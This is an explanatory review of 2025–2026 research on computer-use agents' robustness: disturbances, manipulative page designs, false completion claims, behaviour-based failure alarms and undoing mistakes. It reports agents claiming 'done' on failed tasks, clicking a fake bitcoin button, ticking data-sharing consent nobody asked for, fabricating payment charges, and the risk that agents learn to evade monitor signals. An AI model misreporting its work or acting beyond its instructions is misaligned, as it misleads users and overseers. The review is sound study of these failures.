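On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, a network error cut GPT-4o's success rate from 42% to 2%. When Kara and colleagues added a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error, success returned to 41%. The agent was able to refresh the page but didn't do so without the instruction. On WebArena, a set of mock websites, the error cut success from 12.4% to 3.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 7.1%. Agents there gave up early, averaging about three steps per task, down from almost 13. On REAL, which uses copies of popular sites, the instruction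 didn't help with network errors at all.

Telling the agent to refresh would also be risky in the invoice task. Refreshing is fine when the billing page fails to load. But if the connection drops just after the agent clicks "Send", the error page doesn't show whether the supplier received the reply, and some sites repeat a submission when the user refreshes. The agent should look in the sent folder before it tries again.

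Slow pages caused less trouble, and how much they caused depended on the software that controlled the browser. Script delays of more than five seconds hurt the performance of the agents on WebArena and REAL, while the WebVoyager agent handled delays of up to 30 seconds.

A crash also leaves the agent with an outdated record of what it has done. In one of D-GARA's tasks, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It recognized the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then clicked the search button without retyping the term. It relied on its record of earlier steps, which included entering the term, even though the search bar on the screen now held the app's own suggestions. If an agent made the same mistake in the invoice task, it would save the old billing address and then write to the supplier to confirm the change.

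### Newer models

The models in D-GARA and AgentHijack are now old. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in August on 236 live Android tasks and had people do the tasks too. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| | Undisturbed | Unexpected window or alert | Frozen screen | Sudden switch to another app |
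|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% |

People lost at most about one point, and the models lost between 9 and 15. Models that reason at length before acting weren't clearly more robust than versions that don't.

Gan and colleagues also trained two smaller models on the disturbances. Training with unexpected windows raised GUI-Owl-7B's success rate on tasks containing them from 43% to 54%. Similar training produced smaller gains for frozen screens (42% to 45%) and sudden app switches (26% to 29%). An agent can often handle an unexpected window using only the current screenshot. To notice a frozen screen, it has to compare several screenshots and see that its last few actions did nothing. Gan and colleagues think agents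 rely too heavily on the latest screenshot.

Timing was also the main weakness in the newest test. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven agent programs on 207 short web and phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. Six programs used GPT-5.5, and the seventh was Claude's computer-use agent with Claude Opus 4.8. Timing disturbances, such as delays and incoming calls, reduced the agents' successes by 35%, compared with 16% for changes to how the page looked.

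The software around the model made a large difference even when the model was the same. With GPT-5.5, the best web program's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4% under disturbance. Two phone programs each solved 40% of their tasks undisturbed, but under disturbance one solved 25.7% and the other only 8.6%. The phone figures are rough because there were just 35 tasks. GPT-5.5 also graded the results, though its grades matched human grades in 94% of a sample.

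### Passwords and warnings

There is much less evidence on whether agents hand over or stop when they should, partly because most tests score an agent on finishing the task. In AgentHijack's login check, the agent needed a password it didn't have, and UI-TARS kept trying to continue. An agent that correctly asked the user to sign in would presumably have scored no better. Sun and colleagues built an improved agent in which a second model inspects the screen before work starts and requests a reset if something is wrong. This raised success on the login check from 10.5% to 20.2%. But a test machine is easy to reset, while an expired login requires the user to sign in again.

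Several of the tests also leave out warnings that should make an agent stop. Gan et al. and Zhou et al. made sure that no disturbance made a task impossible, and Wu et al. used only disturbances that leave the user's instruction and intended result unchanged. These rules make the comparison fair, since any drop in performance must come from the agent. But they also exclude the tax-exemption warning, because the agent should respond to it by leaving the task unfinished until the user decides.

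The closest evidence is a test in which Kara and colleagues added a pop-up with a fake offer of free bitcoin and a large green button to 112 web tasks. They wanted the agent to report at once that it couldn't continue. GPT-4o did so in three tasks and clicked the button in the other 109. Qwen2.5-VL, the most cautious of the three models tested, clicked it in 97. The button led to an unrelated prank site, where some agents carried on with the original task. One agent on a shopping task typed "laptop" into the site's search box.

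Disturbances that aren't scams can also make agents less safe. Wu and colleagues listed the unsafe actions and consequences possible in each task and measured the share of runs that avoided all of them. For Claude's computer-use agent, that share fell from 98.6% to 78.6% under disturbance. Most of the other web agents had much smaller drops, but one phone agent fell from 100% to 54.3%. An agent could therefore complete a task and also do something the user didn't want.

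### Screens designed to steer people

Some screens use dark patterns, which are designs that push the user toward a choice that benefits the site's owner, such as a box ticked in advance or a question worded so that people give the wrong answer. Web pages and emails can also contain text written to misdirect the agent.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 manipulative designs in mock shopping, social media and video sites. The agents worked alone and could quit if they got stuck or chose not to continue. OpenAI's Operator avoided 11 of the designs and paused to ask the user about the other five. Claude's computer-use agent avoided ten, asked about four and fell for two.

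The other four agents were general models connected to a browser through separate software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided ten designs and fell for six, without pausing to ask about any of them. All four agents left the preselected option in place, and only Gemini got the trick question right. When asked to subscribe to a video creator, GPT-4o agreed to personalized advertising because it mistook the consent box for a required part of subscribing.

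Tang and colleagues attribute these failures to the agents' focus on the goal. Agents sometimes noticed the problem and continued anyway, because fixing it would have taken extra steps that the user hadn't requested. One agent wrote that the box for sharing information was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in the shopping cart and still went on to the checkout. In the invoice task, the billing form might have a pre-ticked box that lets the supplier share the customer's details. The agent would submit the form with the new address and the box still ticked, although the user never asked to share those details.

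Avoiding a manipulative design isn't strong evidence of good judgment either. All six agents got past false deadlines and messages meant to shame the user, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned the manipulation, and they often took the first or cheapest item on the page. No agent recognized more than six of the 16 designs. Operator gave its reasons only when asked afterward, so they may not reflect how it decided.

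Operator and Claude's agent did better partly because their makers had built in rules about when to ask the user, for example before accepting terms of service. Tang and colleagues counted asking as a success, but asking protects users only if they then make a good choice, and human supervision was tested in a separate experiment. The study had one website per design and used models that are now old, but newer models still have the problem. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 test, misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content reduced the agents' successes by 27% relative to what they would otherwise have been.

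## Does the agent know when it has made a mistake?

Agents usually don't know when they have made a mistake. In tests from 2026, agents that failed a task mostly reported that they had finished it. When researchers restarted agents from runs in which those agents had made a mistake, the agents noticed the mistake less than 40% of the time. A false report of completion causes a silent failure, in which the task looks finished and shows no error message.

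### What "done" is worth

The most detailed count comes from *CURA* (August 2026), in which Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues ran an agent based on the Qwen3.7-Plus model once on each of 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent's gate first checked whether the task was possible, its planner then listed the intermediate goals, and its executor operated the screen for up to 100 steps. The executor could end the run by calling "done" or "fail".

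The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the failures it claimed success at the end, and in 61 of those it mentioned no problem. Of the other seven failures, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by the model provider's content filter. In about 9,100 calls to the model, the executor never chose "fail".

Altogether the agent made 331 completion claims, and 267 of them were true:

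P(success | "done") = 267 / 331 ≈ 0.81

The agent claimed success in 92% of its successful runs (267 of 290) and in 90% of its failed ones (64 of 71). Its claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, barely above the 80.3% of all tasks it solved, so a user who reads "done" learns almost nothing about whether the task succeeded.

The length of the run is a better indicator of whether an agent's claim to be done is true. These claims were true 88% of the time when made within the first ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty steps.

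The executor's reasoning often contained signs of trouble that were missing from its final claim. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for phrases such as "not working", "try again" and "different approach". At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were longer, which explains part of the gap, but the phrases were also about three times as frequent per call in failed runs. In one browser task the executor wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In another it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible." Both runs ended with "done" and scored zero.

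The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception, although they didn't study agents that try to evade oversight. The executor's instructions explain some of the false claims. They were to use "fail" only for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and not to second-guess the gate, but also to call "fail" as soon as a task looked impossible. The gate wrongly let through seven impossible tasks, all of which ended in false claims. In four of them, the executor worked out that the task was impossible but deferred to the gate. The other 57 false claims were on tasks that could be done. In those cases, the executor could at least have mentioned the problem in its closing message, but it almost never did.

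### Do other agents do the same?

Kumar and colleagues also ran a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. Only 96 of its 214 completion claims were true (45%), but it declared failure 142 times. They conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but two agents with different training and prompts are weak evidence for that. The 214 completion claims and the 147 runs in which the weaker agent hit the 100-step limit account for all 361 runs, so most of its admissions of failure probably came only when it ran out of steps.

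Agents also often claim success falsely on the web, at least when a site makes the task harder. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested six agents in September on 519 tasks on mock websites. Each agent did every task once on the normal site and once with an added difficulty, such as a decoy record or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. A competent user could work around every difficulty. When agents declared a task finished on an altered site, they had failed between 54% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 85% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the time.

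In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at step five without opening the order to check. Real sites seldom forge success messages, so a user would probably see fewer false claims than in these tasks. But on the same sites, people's success rate fell by 10 points on the first attempt, compared with 18 to 28 for the agents.

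Claude Opus 4.7's claims to have finished were more informative than the Qwen agent's. It declared only about 65% of its altered-site runs finished. Most of those claims were still wrong, but 45% of those runs had succeeded, compared with 31.6% of all its runs.

Users complain about false reports too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted people's accounts of failures by AI agents of all kinds, and in 10.3% of the accounts the agent had misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed that file. The true share may be higher, because people can only report the false claims they discover.

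Some evidence suggests that newer models are more honest about failure. Anthropic found in its own audit that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of models that control robots, told agents to end each attempt by reporting whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's Astra model correctly reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts, while two agents using Claude Opus did so in 36.8% and 29.3%. Astra failed only 20 times, so its figure is rough. The test also made admitting failure a normal way to finish, unlike the Qwen agent's prompt.

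Some agents falsely claim to have finished a task because they don't look again. In *RUIBench* (2026), another robot test, Claude Code claimed to have finished in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. Yet a separate model could recognize 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's from the final images the agents already had. A dropped object is easier to see than an unsaved form, so this kind of visual check might work less well on a computer.

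### Noticing a mistake partway through

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice their mistakes before the end of a run. Six models attempted 184 long tasks in a mock office with email, banking, a calendar and other applications. When a model failed all three attempts at a task, the researchers kept the best one, which gave them 619 failed runs. Annotators then found the decisive mistake in each run, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded.

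The researchers repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each run contained only one. They replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and returned control to the same model, with the earlier steps as its own history. They gave the model no hint that anything was wrong. Another language model then read the first model's reasoning and judged whether it had recognized a problem in the earlier work.

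| Model | Tasks completed from a clean start | Restarts | Noticed the mistake | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 69 | 37.7% | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 139 | 33.1% | 12.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.9% | 175 | 30.9% | 12.4 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 613 | 28.1% | 42.1 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 683 | 20.2% | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 571 | 19.8% | 30.3 |

Across all 2,250 restarts, the models noticed the mistake about 24% of the time. Better agents noticed more often, but the difference was small compared with the difference in task completion. GPT-5.5's completion rate was 80 percentage points higher than OpenCUA-72B's, but it noticed its mistakes only 17.5 points more often. GPT-5.5 had only 69 restarts, so the order of the top three models could be due to chance.

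The delays in the table are optimistic because they leave out runs in which the model never noticed its mistake. Each delay runs from the mistake to the first sign that the model recognized it, and the averages cover only runs that restarted right at the mistake.

The awareness rates are probably lower than they would be for all mistakes. The test used only tasks that the model had failed three times and mistakes that it had never undone, so it left out every mistake the model had caught and fixed by itself. The judge could also miss cases where the model recognized a mistake but didn't write that down. The judge agreed with human readers in 92% of a sample of 245 runs, though for GPT-5.5 it found nine cases of awareness while they found eleven.

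Training can make an agent better at detecting its own mistakes. After Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, the model detected 31.9% of its mistakes, up from 19.8%.

### Wrong clicks and wrong decisions

A wrong click often produces a visible surprise on the next screen, such as a menu the agent didn't mean to open, but a wrong decision usually leads to a screen that looks as the agent expected. In one task, EvoCUA-32B had to find the wage on the user's most recent tax return. The page listed returns for 2024 and 2023, and the agent opened the one for 2023. The form loaded normally, so nothing on the screen conflicted with its plan.

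Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made a similar mistake when it had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It opened the computer's local calendar instead, and all five events appeared there, but nobody received an invitation. If the invoice agent chose the wrong new address, reloading the supplier's page would show that address, so the check would pass.

Hu and colleagues found that most decisive mistakes in long tasks were misreadings of the screen, bad plans or misjudgments about when to stop. The other 19% were slips in execution, such as a misplaced click or a typing error. Mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step.

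The study doesn't break awareness down by type of mistake, but the repairs give a good idea. When models got control back immediately after the mistake, they repaired 48 runs without help. In 33 of these the mistake was a slip in execution, and in none was it a bad plan. Telling the models that an error existed raised the total by 15, of which 13 were misreadings. Telling them where the error was and what type it was added another 23, including 19 bad plans. So the models could fix some bad plans once somebody pointed them out. (Most runs still failed, because restoring an earlier state is a separate difficulty.)

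Models also miss some visible mistakes. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B once tried to write a post without first clicking in the text box, so the text went into the browser's search bar. It saw that the post was empty but typed into the search bar again.

One reason agents miss their mistakes may be that models are poor at telling what changed between two screens. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) showed eight models screenshots from just before and after a recorded action and asked what the action was. It scored each type of action with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed actions and wrong guesses. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks and 0.95 for typing, but about 0.75 for dragging and 0.66 for key commands such as shortcuts. The best model named the exact keys only 46% of the time.

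Saving a file is often a keyboard shortcut, and Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved and an unsaved file may differ by one character in the title bar. Their test probably left out the hardest cases of this kind, because reviewers removed pairs in which the screenshots didn't settle the answer. In another way the test was harder than real work, where an agent knows which keys it has just pressed and only has to judge whether they had the intended effect.

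In a second test, the models had to put three screenshots from one recording in order, without knowing whether one came from a different recording. The best result was 65.1%, compared with about 8% for guessing. More reasoning barely changed the results. There is no human score for comparison, but a model that can't reliably tell an earlier screen from a later one will have trouble noticing that its work has stalled or gone backward.

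### Alarms that don't ask the agent

Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that ignores what the agent claims and measures how it behaves. It works as follows:

1. The software uses successful runs to estimate what normal steps look like, including how long they take, how much the model writes and how much the screen changes.
2. At each step of a new run, it measures six signals: phrases that suggest a change of approach, the amount of text the model writes, how unusual the step is, how surprising the next screen is, how the agent's visits are spread over different screens, and whether it is still reaching new ones.
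3. It rescales the signals so that a normal step scores about zero, then adds them into one score, Sₜ. A higher score means more risk.
4. It keeps a running total, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).
5. When the total reaches a threshold, the alarm goes off.

Subtracting 0.5 from each step's score lets the total fall during normal steps. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of normal steps doesn't offset later trouble. At the main setting, the threshold was 16.97. If every step scored 4, the total would grow by 3.5 each time and cross the threshold on the fifth step, while the increase from one moderately odd step would soon disappear.

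The researchers chose the threshold using only successful runs. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than a preset share of successful runs will trigger the alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any failures.

With the limit at 10%, the alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run. Its false-alarm rate was 6.6%, meaning that 6.6% of successful runs triggered it. This is different from the share of alarms that were false, which also depends on how many runs succeed. The alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones, so the share of real alarms was:

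30 / (30 + 19) ≈ 0.61

Roughly three alarms in five were real. If the agent failed only 5% of its tasks and the two rates stayed the same, about one alarm in four would be real. Of the 312 runs without an alarm, 41 (13%) had failed, compared with 20% of all runs, so the absence of an alarm isn't very reassuring either.

| Limit on false alarms | Failures caught (of 71) | False alarms (of 290) | Share of alarms that were real | Failures caught by an alarm using only token count |
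|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 7 | 74% | 19 |
| 10% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 24 |
| 20% | 43 | 46 | 48% | 27 |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model writes in. The alarm stayed close to its limits on successful runs that were not used for calibration, but it caught three to five percentage points fewer failures than the table shows.

Once a run is over, the total number of tokens identifies failure almost as well as a more complex alarm. Given one failed run and one successful run, the best combination tested, which uses eight signals, gives the failed run the higher risk score 82.8% of the time. The token total alone does so 80.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the useful information is that failing agents work longer and write more. The other signals help more while the run is still going, if the user can tolerate some false alarms.

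The alarm tends to miss quick failures in which the agent shows no sign of struggling. It caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that used several applications, where agents often struggled for a long time, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the media player and word processor. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan with the wrong formatting rules and scored 0.29. The same agent scored 0.99 when the plan had the right content, and nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs. An invoice agent that confidently entered the wrong address would probably not trigger the alarm.

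The settings also don't carry over to other agents. With a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled until someone recalibrated the threshold. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, adding the screen-surprise signal made predictions worse than with length alone. An agent could learn to avoid the telltale phrases, so Kumar and colleagues advise against training agents to trigger fewer alarms.

With the alarm set to allow 10% false alarms, stopping the agent whenever it went off cut the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, because many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Using the alarm to bring in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, worked better. The stronger model could send a short correction or order a new plan. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, the alarm triggered this 38 times and 23 tasks succeeded. Some of them would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, since agents' results vary from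 run to run.

### Checking the claim itself

If an agent fails without behaving oddly, the remaining way to catch the failure is to check the result when the agent says it is done. Another model can do this check, but it may judge wrongly if it sees only what the agent said or a single screenshot. In Kumar and colleagues' test, a model that judged single screenshots did no better than chance.

Transcripts can be misleading too. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had five models judge the work of customer-service agents that used software tools instead of a screen. No judge scored above 65%, even with the full task specification, on the same scale as the alarm comparison, where 50% is chance. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen.

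False success made up 45% of the agents' failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. It made up only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

*VeriCUA* (2026) checks more directly, by inspecting the computer after the agent has finished. In one example, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Two other automated judges accepted the result, but the verifier found the extra clips in the media store. For the invoice task, a verifier like this could detect an unsaved form by reading the supplier's stored record, and a missing reply by reading the sent folder. To catch a wrong address, it would also have to find out where the agent got the address and whether that source was right.

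## Can the agent undo a mistake and carry on?

Agents usually can't undo a mistake and carry on without help. They seldom notice their own mistakes, and they often fail to fix the ones they do notice. In tests from October and November 2026, the strongest agents recovered unaided from between a sixth and a quarter of the mistakes they faced. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as an email sent in error that the recipient has already read.

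### Three responses to an error

Suppose the invoice agent opens the wrong form on the supplier's website and overwrites the address of the firm's warehouse, which hasn't moved. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to respond to such an error.

| Response | In the invoice task | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the wrong state with a new plan | Open the billing form and enter the new address there | The warehouse address stays wrong |
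| Reset everything and replay the earlier steps | Return every account to its state before the task, then repeat each step up to the error | Nobody has a copy of the supplier's records to return to |
| Restore a sound earlier state and resume | Put the old warehouse address back, then open the billing form | The agent has to know what the old address was |

The agent can continue after a mistake that changes nothing, such as opening the wrong page, but continuing isn't enough if the mistake has changed a record.

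### Why nobody can reset a live account

Resetting works in a laboratory because researchers keep a snapshot of the whole test machine, including any mock websites on it. In the invoice task, the records are on the supplier's computers. The user can't restore them to an earlier state, and if the supplier did, it would also erase what other customers had done since. Replaying every earlier step also takes a lot of time when the task is long.

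*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's saved state does not, in general, restore the outside world. If an agent replies to a supplier and its machine is then restored from a snapshot taken before the reply, the supplier still has the email.

If the agent carries on after being restored to an earlier state, it might resend a reply it has already sent. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, a model words its requests slightly differently after a restore. Outside services then treat the retries as new requests, so a payment can go out twice. To prevent this, the software has to record each irreversible effect and reuse the recorded result instead of repeating the action. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

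The browser's back button has a similar limit. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates a website's temporary state, such as open menus and the scroll position, from its persistent state, such as the records on the company's server. When the agent clicks "Save", the browser sends the server a request to store the new address. The back button brings up an earlier page but sends no request to restore the old address. That page may even show the old address from the browser's memory while the server holds the new one.

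The type of request a browser sends can indicate whether an action changed something. Browsers normally use GET requests to fetch a page, and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests to change something. When WebOperator, a program that lets an agent explore several paths through a website, detects a request that changes something, it stops treating earlier pages as places it can return to and restarts its search from the current page.

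An agent that can return to an earlier state still has to choose a sound one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically perfect snapshot can contain a document that failed its checks or a plan with outdated assumptions. If the agent had already picked the wrong address when the software took the snapshot, restoring it would bring back the wrong address.

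### What the invoice agent can undo

*From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a taxonomy of the effects of actions in mobile apps, classifies actions by whether a user can reverse them instantly, in several steps or not at all. It also considers what remains after a reversal, such as a notification or a confirmation email. The invoice task includes actions of all three kinds.

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | What may remain |
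|---|---|---|
| Searching the mailbox, opening the invoice, finding the billing page | Reversible | Almost nothing, though the email may now show as read |
| Typing the new address without saving | Reversible: clear the field | Nothing, unless the site saves each field automatically |
| Drafting the reply | Reversible: delete the draft | Nothing |
| Saving the new address | Correctable at a cost: enter the old address and save again | A confirmation email, or an invoice already on its way to the wrong address |
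| Sending the reply | Irreversible once the supplier has read it | The original message, even if a correction follows |

A wrong address saved in a form becomes harder to correct with time. A minute later, the agent only has to fill in the form again, but a month later the supplier may have posted several invoices to the wrong place. An email becomes irreversible much sooner. Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. After that, the agent can send a correction, but the supplier may already have acted on the first message, so it matters whether an agent pauses before an irreversible step.

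Repairing damage also takes judgment about what to fix and whom to tell. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 desktop tasks that begin after an agent has done harm. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the error, but these steps can't undo the disclosure if a colleague has already read the file.

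Li and colleagues also collected 1,130 comparisons between written repair plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But two people who rated the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance, so an agent can't assume that every user wants the same repair. The researchers then trained a small model on these preferences to choose among ten plans for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting repairs to Claude's unassisted ones 67% of the time.

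### Testing whether agents can go back

Bang and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether agents can restore an earlier state by themselves. Comparing screenshots isn't enough, because they miss hidden state, such as a changed settings file. The researchers therefore define recovery by what happens next. A restored state counts as equal to the original if the same later actions lead to the same outcome. Let g be the good earlier state, r the restored state and a₁ to aₙ the later actions. If T gives the state that results from taking those actions, recovery requires

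T( r, a₁ … aₙ ) = T( g, a₁ … aₙ )

An agent that typed the old warehouse address back into the form but didn't save the change would fail this test, because the supplier's records would still be wrong at the end.

The experiment ran as follows:

1. An agent completed a task from OSWorld or from Windows Agent Arena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The researchers replayed its actions three times and kept the run only if every replay succeeded.
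2. They replayed the run up to a chosen good state. The same model then had instructions to go off course on purpose. The recovery distance, meaning the number of steps from the good state to the wrong one, was one in the short test and five in the long test. (GPT-5.4 got two steps in the short test because it usually spent the first one looking at the screen.)
3. The agent took over from the wrong state, with a limit on the number of steps it could take.
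4. The software replayed the rest of the original run. Recovery counted only if the task then succeeded and the restored screen had looked almost identical to the original.

Agents that received only their usual instructions rarely recovered. With a limit of two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 27.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 17.9% and EvoCUA-32B in 0.9%. With a limit of ten steps, the rates were 6.4%, 5.2% and 1.4%.

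The two stronger models did worse with more steps, probably because an agent with its usual instructions doesn't stop when it reaches the earlier state. It may pass through that state and carry on with the task, or repair the mistake another way, and the test counts neither as recovery. The figures therefore probably understate how often agents fix their mistakes. But the scoring doesn't fully explain the low rates, because the agents' written reasoning also showed little sign that they were trying to go back.

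The researchers also gave agents a picture of the good state and told them to return to it. This raised recovery by 17.86 percentage points on average across the Linux and Windows tests, but it also made the task much easier, because the agent no longer had to notice the mistake or decide which state to return to.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the small general model Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were trained specifically to operate computers, gained less. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens an agent's ability to go back. The five-step test showed the same pattern, and no model recovered every time.

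### Does recovery help finish the task?

Bang and colleagues tested this by adding recovery to agents' ordinary work on OSWorld. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked each step for errors and chose the state to return to. The agent had ten steps to reach that state before it resumed the task.

| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% | 71.81% |
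| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% | 41.56% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% | 15.74% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% | 51.55% |

The gains were small, and the two models that were weak at recovery did worse. Each figure averages only two runs, and the variation between runs was about as large as the changes, so the result for any one model could be due to chance. Bad recovery plausibly does harm, though, because a failed attempt leaves the computer in another wrong state. Giving EvoCUA-32B more attempts to recover tended to push it further off course.

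In a separate experiment, the researchers took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, restored the machine to an exact earlier state by replaying the recorded actions, and gave the agent up to five tries. Resuming partway through the task worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had only one or two tries. So an agent can make good use of a sound earlier state, but these agents weren't good at getting back to one themselves.

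Newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they may recover more often.

Flawed restorations misled the agents in two ways. The first, which Bang and colleagues call spurious perception, occurred when a leftover detail on the restored screen distracted the agent. In a presentation task, for example, the agent should have selected some text and then clicked the alignment button. After the restoration, the pointer happened to rest on that button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text first.

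In other cases the agent acted as if the restoration had worked. In one, it was changing a document's font and tried to return to a state in which the font menu was open. After the attempt, a terminal window covered the document, but the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still there. The researchers call this a state-tracking failure. The setup may have encouraged the mistake, because the software told the agent that the environment had been restored.

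### Mistakes that lie further back

The researchers in that experiment had introduced the mistakes on purpose, and none was more than five steps old. Hu and colleagues also measured how often agents completed long office tasks when restarted after their own mistakes. Without a hint, GPT-5.5 did so after 21.7% of restarts and Claude Opus 4.8 after 23.7%. No open-weight specialist or small model in the test got above 4.6%.

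Older mistakes were harder to repair. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 29.4% of the time when it restarted right after the mistake and 18.2% of the time 20 steps later. At 25 steps, no model recovered. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, which by then no longer included the mistake. Hu and colleagues think this contributed to the drop to zero, but there is little data on the strongest models at that distance. Claude Opus 4.8 was restarted from there only seven times, and a model with an 18% chance of recovering would fail all seven about a quarter of the time.

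Agents also tended to fix the visible symptom instead of its source. In one task, an agent auditing the user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records, made up the charges, and used them in a saved memo and a draft post. Editing the post would have left the memo wrong and the real records unread. When a mistake had spread to another application, unaided agents went back to the application where it began in only 33% of runs, and no run succeeded without going back. If the invoice agent had found the wrong address in an old email signature, it might correct the address in its reply but leave the wrong one on the supplier's website.

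When told where the mistake was, the agents returned to the right application in 93% of these runs, but they recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they returned. With this hint, GPT-5.5's overall recovery rate rose to 42.0%.

The newest evidence comes from agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models in November on errors that agents had made in customer-service, personal-app and other tasks. To recover fully, a model had to correct the error and finish the task, and in customer-service tasks it also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a repair plan. These rates include errors that nobody could have fixed. Of the errors in its test that had a proven fix, it fully recovered from only 54% with the plan.

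An agent can finish a task without repairing its mistake. In 40 of 84 successful runs on the personal-app tasks, the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, was still there at the end. Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 other runs step by step to see when repair became impossible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and each time it was the mistaken action itself, so only prevention could have helped. In 14 others, the mistake could still be fixed at the end of the run, so better recovery could help.

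### Searching with a way back

One remedy is to treat the task as a search through a tree, as *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does. Each screen is a point in the tree, and each possible action is a branch. The agent follows one branch until it finishes or gets stuck. If it gets stuck, it goes back to the nearest screen with an untried action. An earlier agent could undo only its latest step, but Lu and colleagues found that agents usually take several steps down a wrong path before they recognize it.

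The program has a planner that divides the task into smaller ones, an executor that clicks and types, and a tracker that decides after each action whether to continue, go back or stop. When the agent goes back successfully, the program records the failed path so that the next plan avoids it.

BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, compared with 26.3% with backtracking turned off. The difference is about seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts reached a valid state, according to its own tracker. The experiment used GPT-4o and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both now old, and a stronger model might make better use of the method.

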